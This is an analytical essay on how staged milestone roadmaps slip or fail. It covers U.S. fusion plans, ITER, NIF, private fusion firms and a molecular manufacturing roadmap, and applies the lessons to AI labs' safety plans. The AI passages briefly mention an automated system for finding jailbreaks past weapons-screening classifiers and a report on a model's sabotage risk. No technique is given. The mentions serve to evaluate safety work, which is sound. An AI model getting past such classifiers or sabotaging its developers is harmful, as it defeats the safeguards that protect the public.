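# How staged milestone roadmaps fail, and what that implies for alignment research agendas

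## What is a staged milestone roadmap, and what counts as failure?

A staged milestone roadmap is a published plan for reaching a distant technical goal through ordered stages, each ending in a stated result called a *milestone*. A milestone may or may not have a date. Government agencies have written such roadmaps for fusion power and quantum computing, and chip makers have written them jointly. AI companies now write them for the safety of their own systems.

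*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a handbook for Sandia, an American weapons and research laboratory, gives a definition that still works. A technology roadmap starts from a need, then identifies the performance a system must reach to meet it, the technologies that might achieve that performance, and the milestones on the way. In Garcia and Bray's example, the need is a car that uses less fuel. Lightweight composite materials are one possible answer, so planners should start with the need to use less fuel, not with the composites. They also distinguish the roadmap, a high-level strategy, from the project plan, which covers specific projects and activities. They allow for pursuing several paths at once when uncertainty or risk is high.

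Sandia took the American chip industry as its model. Garcia's *Introduction to technology roadmapping* describes how the Semiconductor Industry Association got its members to agree on performance targets and a common research path, culminating in a 1992 workshop. Those companies knew their technology well. *Bringing the Fuzzy Front End into Focus*, by Beck, Boyack and colleagues, calls planning "relatively straightforward" when an organisation has a history in a field and knows where the technology is going, and much less so when applications are still embryonic. Fusion power and AI safety are both closer to the embryonic case, so the chip makers' success is weak evidence that roadmaps will work for them.

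A full roadmap includes dependencies, the earlier results that a later stage needs, and usually an assumption about money. It may also include *gates*, decision points at which the next stage may begin only if a stated condition holds. People tend to leave these parts out when they quote a roadmap. The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) scheduled reviews after which managers might "move ahead, mark time, retreat, change approach". It also made the completion date depend on the budget, so quoting a date from such a plan without its budget misrepresents what the planners claimed.

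### A target is not a forecast

Garcia and Bray wrote that roadmaps can build consensus about needs, help experts forecast, coordinate development across a company or an industry, and, above all, inform decisions about where to invest. They added that a roadmap can also serve as a marketing tool. These uses favor different dates for the same milestone, but a plan usually gives only one. A forecaster wants a date that is as likely to prove early as late. A research manager may prefer one that is a little too tight, because it keeps people moving. Anyone asking a legislature for money has a reason to name an early year.

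Some planners say whether a milestone is a target or a prediction, but even they can mix the two. The Quantum Information Science and Technology Experts Panel, in *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004), called its objective for 2012 "a desired outcome, not a prediction". A few pages later, the panel also thought it "realistic to predict" that small-scale fault-tolerant quantum computing, which keeps working despite errors in its parts, would arrive within a decade.

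A missed date can mean several things. If the planners were forecasting, it counts against their judgement. If they were stating an ambition, some misses are a good sign, since a team that hits every target has probably chosen easy ones. If the date assumed funding that never came, the funder is partly to blame, but so are planners who assume generous budgets decade after decade. And if they chose the date to make people work harder, it served its purpose if people did so, even though it was missed.

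Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, explicitly uses its roadmap in that last way. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's public goals as a "forcing function" to get many departments to coordinate on work that none of them could finish alone.

### Alignment and the plans made for it

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern AI models on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so they cannot read a model's program to learn what it will do in a situation they did not foresee. Anthropic's stated aim is that its models should not cause harm on their own initiative and should behave in line with a published "Constitution" that describes the character and principles it wants Claude to have.

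An *alignment research agenda* is a published programme of research meant to solve alignment, or a named part of it. One example is *The Checklist* (2024), written by the head of a technical safety research group at Anthropic. It lists the major goals that a developer in Anthropic's position would need to reach for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well, and presents them as the author's personal, current best guess. Agendas vary a good deal in how binding they are.

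A *lab safety plan* is an AI company's published commitment to have specific safeguards in place at specific levels of capability. The level that triggers a safeguard is a *capability threshold*. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalled the reasoning from 2023, when he and the evaluation group METR were developing the idea. If a company's policy said that training a model with capability X was unsafe until protections Y existed, the company would try very hard to build Y. He says this never relied on ironclad promises, because the embarrassment of falling short would be enough to motivate the company.

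Some of the goals in these plans are therefore weaker than commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and promises that the company will grade its progress on them openly. GovAI, an AI governance institute, notes in its outside summary, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that the company accepts that a shortfall would "reflect poorly" on it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz is blunter in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Such goals can still be scored, because a public goal with a date and a test can fail whether or not anyone promised to meet it.

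People who work on alignment have good reasons to use staged plans. Successive models bring new abilities, and particular dangers come with particular abilities, so it is natural to tie protections to stages. Researchers also cannot test systems that do not exist yet, which pushes them to focus on the next stage rather than the final one. Anthropic admitted that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. A staged plan lets a company be definite about next year while staying vague about what follows. It also serves the older purposes of roadmaps, since Anthropic hopes that rival developers will copy its goals and wants policymakers to see where safety practice is heading.

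Delays have different consequences in fusion and AI safety, however. Fusion researchers who finish ten years late have delayed a benefit. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself, and it expects to have accomplished most of its safety goals by then. If these capabilities arrive on time but the safety work is late, the systems will be dangerous before the protections are ready.

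People planning for alignment have thus adopted a planning method with a long record in other fields. To judge how useful that record is to them, we need to know why some earlier roadmaps slipped while others stayed on schedule, and whether the same causes apply when the goal is a trustworthy AI system.

### Dates and conditions

A date-based milestone is due on a set day. Anthropic, for example, aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. A condition-based milestone is due when a specified circumstance arises. The table at the centre of Anthropic's policy uses milestones of this kind. One row covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The company pairs it with protections that include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls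 and tighter security.

Another row covers automated research, and there the company tried to define the condition precisely. It will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. Doubling means as much progress in one year as the earlier trend would have given in two.

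A missed date is easy to see, but a milestone tied to a condition can fail less visibly. The threshold may be crossed before the safeguard is ready, or the people responsible may be unable to tell whether it has been crossed. Something like the second failure had begun to happen by February 2026. In the version history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

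Planners can also set a gate that combines a date with a condition. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its newest frontier model by six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the aim was to let safety measures keep pace with development. With such a gate, somebody has to review progress by the date, and the condition gives them grounds to hold back the release. The weakness here is that outsiders have no way to check whether Anthropic is "satisfied".

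### Five kinds of failure

"The roadmap failed" can describe five quite different outcomes.

- A milestone is *late* when people reach it after the date in the plan, and the gap between the two dates is the *slippage*. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) has a small example: the company moved the first phase of a study of extreme security practices from 15 May to 30 September 2026, to free resources for other security work, and finished on the new date, with a slippage of four and a half months.
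- It is *abandoned* when the planners stop trying to reach it, as when OpenAI gave its Superalignment programme four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI and disbanded the team within one.
- It is *bypassed* when the field takes another route and no longer needs the step. A near case is a check on training data that Anthropic had planned and then stopped running routinely, because it turned up nothing that existing reviews were not already catching.
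- It is *hollow* when people meet it as worded and the final goal comes no closer in the way the plan assumed. By 2004 researchers using nuclear magnetic resonance had completed several of the steps set by the Quantum Information Science and Technology Experts Panel, with a technique that the panel itself thought unlikely to grow into a large quantum computer.
- It is *redefined after the fact* when someone alters the target once the result is in. Anthropic set out to build a prototype of "provable inference", a way of proving which version of a model produced an output. On reporting success it switched to the broader term "inference verification", explaining that the old name suggested a narrower approach than it now thinks necessary.

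These outcomes are not equally bad. Bypassing a milestone can be excellent news, since it means somebody found an easier route. Abandoning a line of work at a gate may be what the gate was for. Redefinition is harder to judge, because changing a milestone to reflect what was learned looks the same from outside as changing it to avoid a failure. It helps to ask whether the new wording is easier to satisfy, and whether the change came before or after the result.

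A revision from July 2026 shows how close the judgement can be. Anthropic had promised to update its public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". Under the new wording, the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the updated text, which will normally be later than the internal update. The company called this a clarification. It also loosens the commitment, though the company made the change before the goal's October deadline and kept the old wording public.

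One goal can also end in several of these ways at once. That promise was part of a wider goal with a target date of 1 October 2026, which Anthropic retired on 19 October. By then, Anthropic had kept the Constitution public and reported results on alignment with it for every model it assessed. But it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had dropped the check on training data. Neither "met" nor "missed" describes that outcome accurately, so the parts need separate scores.

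### How to score a milestone

Scoring a target fairly requires its original wording, the conditions the planners attached, and the confidence they expressed. It also requires knowing what people achieved, when, and by which route. The original wording matters because planners can change a target in a later edition without saying so. The route matters because planners may hit their date by a path they didn't foresee, which would make them right about the timing but wrong about the stages.

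A statement of confidence is the part of a roadmap most often missing, and a vague one is not much better than none. The quantum panel called its goals "ambitious but attainable" in 2004, and Anthropic described its own as "ambitious, yet achievable" twenty-two years later. A count of goals met and missed could not contradict either phrase, but it could contradict a graded level of confidence. If a team reaches six of its ten goals, that result is roughly consistent with having reported moderate confidence in all ten, but not high confidence.

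Anthropic keeps an archive of its former goals with their old wording, target dates and confidence levels, so the rule is easy to try out there. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the collective abilities of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The goal covered only the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would meet the goal. It had a technical path in mind but warned that research progress is hard to predict.

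It finished on 6 October 2026, twelve weeks early, by the expected route of automation. The company compared its system with the best human submissions in 24 pairings, covering eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system did better in 23 and matched the human result in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

By the rule, this milestone was reached early and as planned, although Anthropic both wrote the test and graded the result. It is harder to tell whether the milestone is hollow. Anthropic wanted the method because it might help the company stay ahead of state-backed attackers, and bounty hunters are weaker opponents.

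## What happened to the fusion roadmaps?

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, as happens in the sun. To do this on Earth, researchers have to heat a gas of hydrogen isotopes to about 100 million degrees, which turns it into a *plasma* of loose nuclei and electrons. They must then hold the plasma together long enough for the nuclei to fuse. Most fusion roadmaps rely on magnetic fields for this, usually in a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped machine that Soviet physicists developed.

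Physicists track progress by the *gain*, Q, which is the fusion power a plasma produces divided by the power used to heat it. *Breakeven* is Q = 1. A power plant needs a much higher Q, because it loses energy converting heat into electricity and has to power its own magnets and heaters. In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Rowberg (2000) put the required Q above 10 and the best result from the largest tokamaks at about 0.6.

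### The 1976 plan

The 1976 plan from the U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) gave five schedules, which the planners called Logics. They said they needed several because other people would decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it.

| Logic | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Cost from fiscal 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Level research effort | Possibly never | No total |
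| II | Moderate expansion | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to Logic IV, faster plans were slightly cheaper because the laboratories would have had fewer years of running costs. Logic V cost more because it called for building more machines in parallel. The planners also pointed out that a programme could aim for the same year on a smaller budget if it took more risk by requiring less research and fewer demonstrated results before each new step.

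They worked out Logic III in detail as their reference case. Its main line had four machines:

- The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in mid-1981. It would be the first American magnetic machine to burn deuterium and tritium, the two hydrogen isotopes that fuse most easily.
- An ignition test reactor would follow in 1985. *Ignition*, in a magnetic machine, means that the plasma's own fusion reactions keep it hot.
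- An experimental power reactor would make net electricity, reliably, by 1991.
- A demonstration reactor would run in 1998 and be close enough to a commercial plant for industry to take over.

This schedule left very little time to learn from one machine before committing to the next. Work on the ignition reactor was to start in 1979, two years before TFTR ran. Work on the experimental power reactor would start in 1985, the year the ignition reactor was due, and work on the demonstration reactor in 1991, again the year its predecessor was due. (What such chains of stages do to a completion date is a matter for the section on why staged plans slip.)

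The plan did have gates, in the form of a "critical parameter assessment" for each family of machines: tokamaks in 1979, magnetic mirrors (straight devices that reflect the plasma back at each end) in 1982, and the remaining designs in 1985. Reviewers would rate each critical parameter good, fair or poor, then give one overall rating for the physics and another for the engineering. These ratings would determine which machine to build next. If the 1979 results were good, the programme could skip the ignition reactor, go straight to an experimental power reactor, and have a demonstration plant by 1995. If the ratings were pessimistic, the programme would first build another large hydrogen experiment, delaying the plant to 2005. If they were poor, managers would reassess in 1982, when TFTR's results would be available. If managers chose to wait, a mirror machine could overtake the tokamak, with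 a demonstration plant around 2004.

The planners asked what the current machines made possible, which they called "roll-forward" planning, and also worked backward from the finished plant, which they called "roll-back". The roll-back exercise identified 21 elements that a demonstration reactor would need. Four concerned physics, such as keeping impurities out of the plasma. The other 17 included materials, maintenance, tritium handling and economics. Each element had to pass through early, high-confidence, definitive and finally full-scale prototype tests. A large machine had to be justified partly by the level of test it would provide for each element.

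This is a better roadmap than most. It has conditions, alternative routes, prices and a list of what the final product requires, and its authors warned that it "is not a roadmap to be followed blindly to the end goal". The main line still came out like this:

| Logic III milestone | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TFTR starts operating | Mid-1981 | First plasma in December 1982 |
| Ignition test reactor | 1985 | The US built none |
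| Experimental power reactor | 1991 | The US built none |
| Demonstration reactor | 1998 | The US built none |

TFTR was about a year and a half late. It cost $314 million, against a planned $228 million, according to GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a review by Congress's auditors. By then the Department of Energy (DOE), which had taken over from ERDA, was hoping for breakeven in 1986. TFTR did not burn its intended fuel mixture until December 1993, and its gain peaked at around 0.3. It briefly produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power, so it met the 1976 summary's objective of demonstrating fusion energy from deuterium and tritium. It missed breakeven, which was a later and harder target.

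### The plans that followed

In 1980 Congress wrote the late-1990s goal into law. The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* called for an engineering device with a burning plasma by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. The Act said that funds "rather than technical barriers" were limiting progress, and that the acceleration would require doubling the budget within seven years. But it authorised money only for fiscal 1981, and even that depended on another bill. The DOE had opposed an earlier version as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

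Funding fell short almost at once. GAO calculated that the fiscal 1983 budget was 24 percent below the level in the Act, and the DOE had already dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. It now planned to build a single machine intermediate between the two, and to choose the design some time after 1988. The Act also required a comprehensive management plan by January 1982, but the DOE, citing budget uncertainty, only started writing it that month and had not delivered it fifteen months later.

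The choice of design never became a real contest either. The 1976 planners had wanted to use the assessments to choose between tokamaks and mirrors, and officials told the auditors that they would prove the mirror concept before picking a design. But the department later shut down its large mirror machine when budgets stopped growing, which settled the choice on budget grounds instead.

The next plan, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985), dropped the target date. It replaced the goal of a working reactor by 2000 with establishing "the scientific and technological base required for fusion energy". The stated reason was that the energy crisis had eased and deploying fusion early had no added value. The new milestones were also much harder to fail. One, for around 1990, was to have "sufficient" understanding of tokamak plasmas to allow a cost-effective burning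 plasma experiment. Scoring that milestone would first require settling who decides what is sufficient.

Eight leaders of fusion laboratories, universities and industry tried to restore a schedule in *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990). They proposed an American burning plasma experiment, a share in an international test reactor, and a demonstration plant around 2020. Their plan required about $600 million a year by the mid-1990s, in 1990 dollars, nearly twice what Congress was then providing. The DOE adopted 2025 as its target, and in 1995 a review panel still found that date reasonable if the funding came through. The American Institute of Physics reported that the department's plan then called for $366 million in fiscal 1996, rising to $860 million in the 2000s.

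Congress cut the fusion budget from $373 million in fiscal 1995 to $244 million in fiscal 1996. (Rowberg calls this a 40 percent cut, but by the figures in his table it was about a third.) Congress also told the DOE to concentrate on plasma science. TFTR closed in 1997, and the US left the international reactor project the following year. By 2000 the department had no target date for commercial fusion, and planners were speaking of a demonstration reactor sometime in the next 50 years, compared with 22 years in 1976.

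### Missing money or harder physics?

Fusion researchers explain this record by saying that the country never funded the plan. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, plotted actual budgets against Logic III to make the point. A similar chart that has circulated online for years labels the lowest level of effort "fusion never" and shows actual budgets falling below it. The label is a fair paraphrase of ERDA's planners, who warned that a practical system might never come at the pace of Logic I.

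Converted to 1978 dollars, the appropriations in Rowberg's table add up to about $4.5 billion for fiscal 1978 to 1998, while Logic III required $15.5 billion over the same years. Congress gave slightly more than Logic II required in 1978 and 1979, but less from 1980 on, and the gap widened each time the plan reached a year in which a big machine was due. By 1990 the programme was receiving about $173 million in 1978 dollars, while Logic II called for $613 million and Logic III for $746 million.

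The order of events also favours this explanation. In a passage that Dean quotes, a DOE panel that had reviewed the physics found in June 1980 that the country was ready to move on to the engineering stage, but the money for the next machine did not come. Budgets had fallen below the Act's levels by 1982, before the department began telling Congress that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. The experiments that were funded also went well. Baldwin and colleagues estimated that gain had improved more than ten-thousandfold in about 15 years, almost all of it on machines begun before funding fell.

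Dean is not a neutral source, because he chaired the committee that prepared the 1976 plan and co-wrote the 1990 plan with, among others, the heads of laboratories that would have spent the money. In 1985 the DOE had the opposite incentive, because it had to justify a smaller programme. It admitted that some problems had "proven to be more difficult to solve than originally anticipated", and that nobody could yet design a fusion reactor.

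Still, several facts suggest that money was not the whole problem. Congress funded TFTR, but it was late, over budget and short of breakeven. Europe and Japan did not depend on Congress, and by 2000 their programmes were considerably larger than the American one, so at least one of them should have got further if American funding were the only obstacle. Europe's JET tokamak holds the record gain for a magnetic machine, at about 0.67, but neither Europe nor Japan has built a demonstration plant.

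Even with full funding, Logic III might well have produced an ignition reactor that was finished on schedule but failed to ignite. In the early 1980s, physicists found that tokamak plasmas lose heat faster as heating power increases. In 1982 a German team discovered a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled the time the plasma held its heat. Designers of a reactor begun in 1979 would have fixed its size before anyone knew either of these things.

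Materials are a similar worry. The structure around a fusion plasma has to survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and researchers need an intense neutron source to find out which materials will last. ERDA planned to have one running by 1981. In 1990, Baldwin and colleagues still listed a neutron source among the facilities to be started. More money would have helped, but whatever the budget, the available neutrons limit how fast a metal ages in testing.

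Physics alone does not explain the record either, because three of the four main machines in Logic III were never built and so cannot have failed on their physics. The price of oil explains the timing of funding losses better than technical difficulty does. Congress raised fusion budgets quickly during the energy shocks of the 1970s, let them level off as oil grew cheaper, and cut them deeply in 1995, when it was trying to reduce federal spending.

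The two causes also reinforced each other. Rowberg thinks the prospect of paying for another 40 or 50 years is a major reason Congress turned the programme toward science. Each delay added to the years of funding still needed, which made the funding harder to defend and led to more delay.

The shortage of money is enough to explain why the US had no demonstration reactor in 1998, but the planned funding might not have produced one. The plan's forecast depended on funding that never came, so the record provides little evidence about whether the forecast was any good. It does count against the assumption, repeated in 1980 and 1990, that Congress would sustain a rising budget for two or more decades without an energy crisis to motivate it. By 1990 the planners had plenty of evidence against that assumption.

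### Ignition with lasers, ten years late

One American fusion project, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, did get its money. It uses 192 laser beams to squeeze a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium until they fuse. The nuclear weapons programme pays for it because small fusion explosions help scientists maintain warheads without testing them. In 2004 Dean contrasted NIF's healthy budget with that of the underfunded magnetic programme, and reported that ignition was expected around 2010.

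The laser was finished in 2009, and the National Ignition Campaign had until the end of September 2012 to reach ignition. For NIF, this means a gain above 1, where the capsule releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target. The campaign fell far short. Computer models had predicted that the capsules would ignite, but they released much less energy than expected. The implosions were lopsided, and instabilities mixed cold material from the shell into the hot fuel.

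Researchers spent another decade changing the capsules, the laser pulses and the metal cylinder that holds the target. In August 2021 a shot reached a gain of about 0.7. On 5 December 2022, another shot delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of about 1.5. By April 2025 the facility had reached a fusion yield of 8.6 megajoules and a gain above 4.

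NIF is the clearest evidence in this history that physics can delay a well-funded milestone by ten years. It uses a different method from the tokamak, so it does not prove that the 1976 machines would have had the same trouble. But NIF's planners had much better computers than ERDA's did and were planning only a few years ahead, and their models were still badly wrong about conditions nobody had yet produced.

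The 2022 NIF result delivered what the planners wanted for weapons research, but it is close to a hollow milestone for electricity, because the gain compares the fusion energy only with the laser light that entered the target. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to produce that light, about a hundred times the fusion energy that came out. A power plant would also need to fire several times a second, and NIF fires about once a day at most.

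### ITER's two baselines

ITER, the international reactor that the US left in 1998 and rejoined in 2003, is under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US share the work. ITER is a tokamak with a target gain of 10, meaning 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity. In the 1976 plan's sequence, it belongs somewhere around the ignition test reactor that was due in 1985.

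ITER's 2016 *baseline*, its official schedule, set *first plasma*, the first time the machine makes any plasma, for December 2025 and operation with deuterium and tritium for 2035. The pandemic and defects in very large parts then delayed the work. The edges of vacuum vessel sections did not match well enough to weld, and cooling pipes on the thermal shields cracked. The new baseline, published in 2024, has no first-plasma milestone of the old kind. It schedules the start of research operation for 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation for 2039.

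| Milestone | 2016 baseline | 2024 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| First plasma | December 2025 | Dropped |
| Start of research operation | None of this kind | 2034 |
| Magnets at full energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

The milestones that appear in both baselines slipped by three or four years. Many people read the change as a nine-year delay, from 2025 to 2034, but those dates are for different events. The 2025 date was for first plasma, a brief, low-current test in an incomplete machine, after which engineers would have stopped and spent years installing more of the interior. The 2034 date is for starting up a much more complete machine, and is meant to begin more than two years of experiments.

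First plasma at ITER would have proved that the vacuum vessel, magnets, cooling and control systems could work together, which matters a lot in a machine whose parts come from factories on three continents. Finding a faulty magnet in 2025 would have been better than finding it in 2034. But first plasma would have shown nothing about gain or how a large burning plasma behaves, which are what ITER is being built to study. It would have provided almost no evidence about fusion power, though newspapers would certainly have reported it as a triumph.

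So the managers had decent technical reasons for dropping the milestone, but they dropped it when they were about to miss it. The replacement tests more than the original did, which is evidence that they weren't trying to make the target easier. However, the project will now have no plasma of any sort until the mid-2030s, so for about a decade outsiders will have to judge ITER by its construction progress.

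### The private companies

Private investors had put nearly $10 billion into fusion companies by 2025, and the DOE now pays some of these firms as they reach agreed milestones. The companies promise to move much faster than governments. Two have made claims specific enough to check.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. The design relies on a newer kind of superconductor that allows much stronger magnets. A stronger field holds a plasma at higher pressure, so a far smaller machine than ITER could reach a similar gain. The company's published calculations give SPARC a gain of about 11, with a more cautious target of 2. It originally planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In January 2026 it installed the first of the 18 large magnets that surround the plasma, and expected to switch the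 machine on in 2027.

SPARC's schedule has slipped by about two years, which is modest by the standards of this field for a machine that nobody has built before. However, the project has so far mostly tested manufacturing and construction. Testing the physics requires a plasma to measure, and the worst surprises at TFTR and NIF came after the machines were switched on.

Helion, in Washington state, is pursuing a less conventional design. Its machines fire two rings of plasma at each other and squeeze them with magnets. The company aims to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water to drive a turbine. In 2021 it said that its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity in 2024. Polaris only began operating at the end of that year, and Helion missed the target. In 2023 the company had agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028.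 By September 2026 it was hedging its public statements.

Helion's milestone of net electricity is hard to meet on a technicality, because the output has to cover everything the machine consumes, including the losses that NIF's gain excludes. But it skips several steps that the 1976 planners thought they needed, so a miss in 2024 leaves outsiders with little idea of how far away the company is. They could judge that better if Helion had published a series of gains from its earlier prototypes.

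## What happened to the molecular manufacturing roadmap?

The 2007 roadmap for molecular manufacturing had sponsors and more than 70 contributors, but it was nobody's job to carry it out. By contrast, a government department or a company wrote each fusion plan, asked for the money, and later had to explain the delays.

Molecular manufacturing means building things by putting molecules in programmed positions. Chemists usually mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. Living cells come closer, because their ribosomes make proteins by linking amino acids in the order encoded in a strand of RNA. Advocates want machines that also follow instructions but work with many more materials, including hard ones such as ceramics and diamond.

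### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made molecular manufacturing famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. In a more technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated how stiff, diamond-like machine parts would behave, including how much heat would make them vibrate and how often a reaction would go wrong. The central operation was *mechanosynthesis*, in which a machine holds a reactive molecule against a chosen spot, so that position determines which bond forms. He concluded that a desktop factory could make roughly its own weight in products every hour, but he had no way to build the first one.

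Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, published two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need to hold many atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its "fat fingers" would not fit into the space. He also argued that the fingers would be "sticky", because atoms would bond to them and stay attached. Drexler answered in a published exchange in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes build proteins without them. Smalley replied that biological machines work in water, where nobody could make steel or crystalline silicon, and that Drexler had not shown what chemistry would work without water.

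Smalley's first argument was weak against Drexler's actual proposal. In 2003 a Japanese team used a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a crystal and put one back, by mechanical force alone. But they did it at 78 kelvin, and moving single atoms of one element falls far short of a general method of construction. Smalley's question about which reactions would work was a good one that only experiments could answer.

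The US National Research Council reached a similar view in 2006, when it reviewed the federal nanotechnology programme for Congress. Its committee found that people could calculate the speed, error rates and efficiency of molecular manufacturing systems in theory but could not predict them with confidence. It did not call the technology impossible, and it recommended experiments to test the models. The committee also doubted that simple self-assembly could make very complex products, because errors accumulate as parts are added. For instance, if each of 1,000 joins works 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of the finished objects will be free of errors.

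### What the roadmap set out

The project began in 2005 with a $250,000 grant from the Waitt Family Foundation. In the announcement, *Foresight Nanotech Institute Launches Nanotechnology Roadmap*, the foundation's Ted Waitt complained that nanotechnology's promise had "continued to be twenty years away for the past twenty years". Foresight, a think tank that promotes the field, partnered with Battelle, which manages several American national laboratories. Three of those laboratories hosted workshops.

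The result was *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), by Battelle and the Foresight Nanotech Institute. It covers "atomically precise manufacturing", a broader term than "molecular manufacturing" that includes techniques already in use. The chemist Damian Allis, a contributor, insisted it was not a molecular manufacturing roadmap, though he admitted the difference was largely semantic. In an essay also titled *Productive Nanosystems*, Allis reported that Drexler, one of the project's three technical leaders, now called his original replicator obsolete for practical reasons.

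The planners proposed two routes. The first was biomolecular self-assembly, in which parts drift in a liquid and bind where their surfaces match. DNA would form the frameworks, and proteins would attach other components to them. This route looked promising because in 2006 Paul Rothemund had introduced *DNA origami*, which uses many short strands of DNA to fold a long one into a chosen shape. Self-assembly makes billions of copies at once, but the products are about as stiff as epoxy, and DNA then cost dollars per milligram.

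The second route used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle fine enough to detect and move single atoms. The process is very precise but extremely slow. John Randall of Zyvex Labs, another of the technical leaders, described it in Foresight Institute's *Proceedings of the Roadmap Working Group* (2007). An operator starts with hydrogen-coated silicon and uses the needle to knock off chosen hydrogen atoms. A gas then deposits silicon only on the bare spots, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

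Eventually the two routes would converge on nanoscale machines that build solid materials, and each generation of machines would help to make the next. The planners gave dates as ranges of years from 2007:

| Level | Dates implied | What laboratories would have | State by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 2009–2017 | Arrays of tips building layered crystals; self-assembled composites of about 10 million atoms | DNA structures passed this size; the tip arrays did not arrive |
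| Level 1 | 2012–2022 | Tip arrays building varied 3D structures; artificial machines making polymers for composites, about a gram per run | Small demonstrations |
| Level 2 | 2017–2032 | Nanoscale machines that build solid engineering materials | No known example |
| Level 3 | 2022–2037 | Arrays of these machines, making systems as complex as the large products of 2007 | No known example |
| Level 3+ | 2022–2037 or later | The same on a larger scale, with products of about a kilogram | No known example |

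These ranges are so wide that a forecaster would learn little if one proved correct, and the last has no end date. For the tip arrays, the planners entered question marks for the size and quantity of the products. They explained that "the absence of concrete designs limits conclusions that can be drawn" about development times and costs.

Randall also divided the scanning-probe route into seven phases, without dates, that began with one tip working in silicon, moved on to two materials, a thousand tips, a million tips and printed templates, and ended with nanoscale machines that could make more of themselves. He listed products for the early phases, starting with measurement standards for chip makers. Burrows, a laboratory scientist who contributed to the project and reported on its launch, wrote that Randall expected the first commercial products within five years (Burrows 2007).

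### The parts that advanced

The biomolecular route did well. In 2017 Hendrik Dietz's group in Munich assembled DNA structures weighing more than a billion daltons, or roughly 100 million atoms. The roadmap had expected its next generation of structures, due by 2017, to be a tenth of that size. The same year, the group used viruses that infect bacteria to produce DNA for origami structures, and estimated that large-scale production would cost a few hundred dollars a gram. That would be a huge saving, but the planners had hoped for dollars per kilogram.

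Protein design has advanced further. In 2007 the planners warned that design software could become a bottleneck, because finding a protein that folds into a desired shape means searching a vast number of sequences. Machine learning has since made that search much easier. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and in 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a particle his colleagues designed.

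However, the DNA milestone seems to have done little to advance molecular manufacturing. The planners wanted large DNA frameworks to hold the parts of machines that could build with tougher materials, but most researchers wanted them for medicine, measurement or basic science.

Work on the machines themselves has produced only demonstrations. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a thread and picks up three amino acids in order. It takes hours to form each bond, while a ribosome forms around twenty a second. Chemists also have to build the sequence into the thread beforehand. This is an artificial machine that makes a short polymer, and it arrived within the Level 1 dates, but it is far from making useful materials by the gram.

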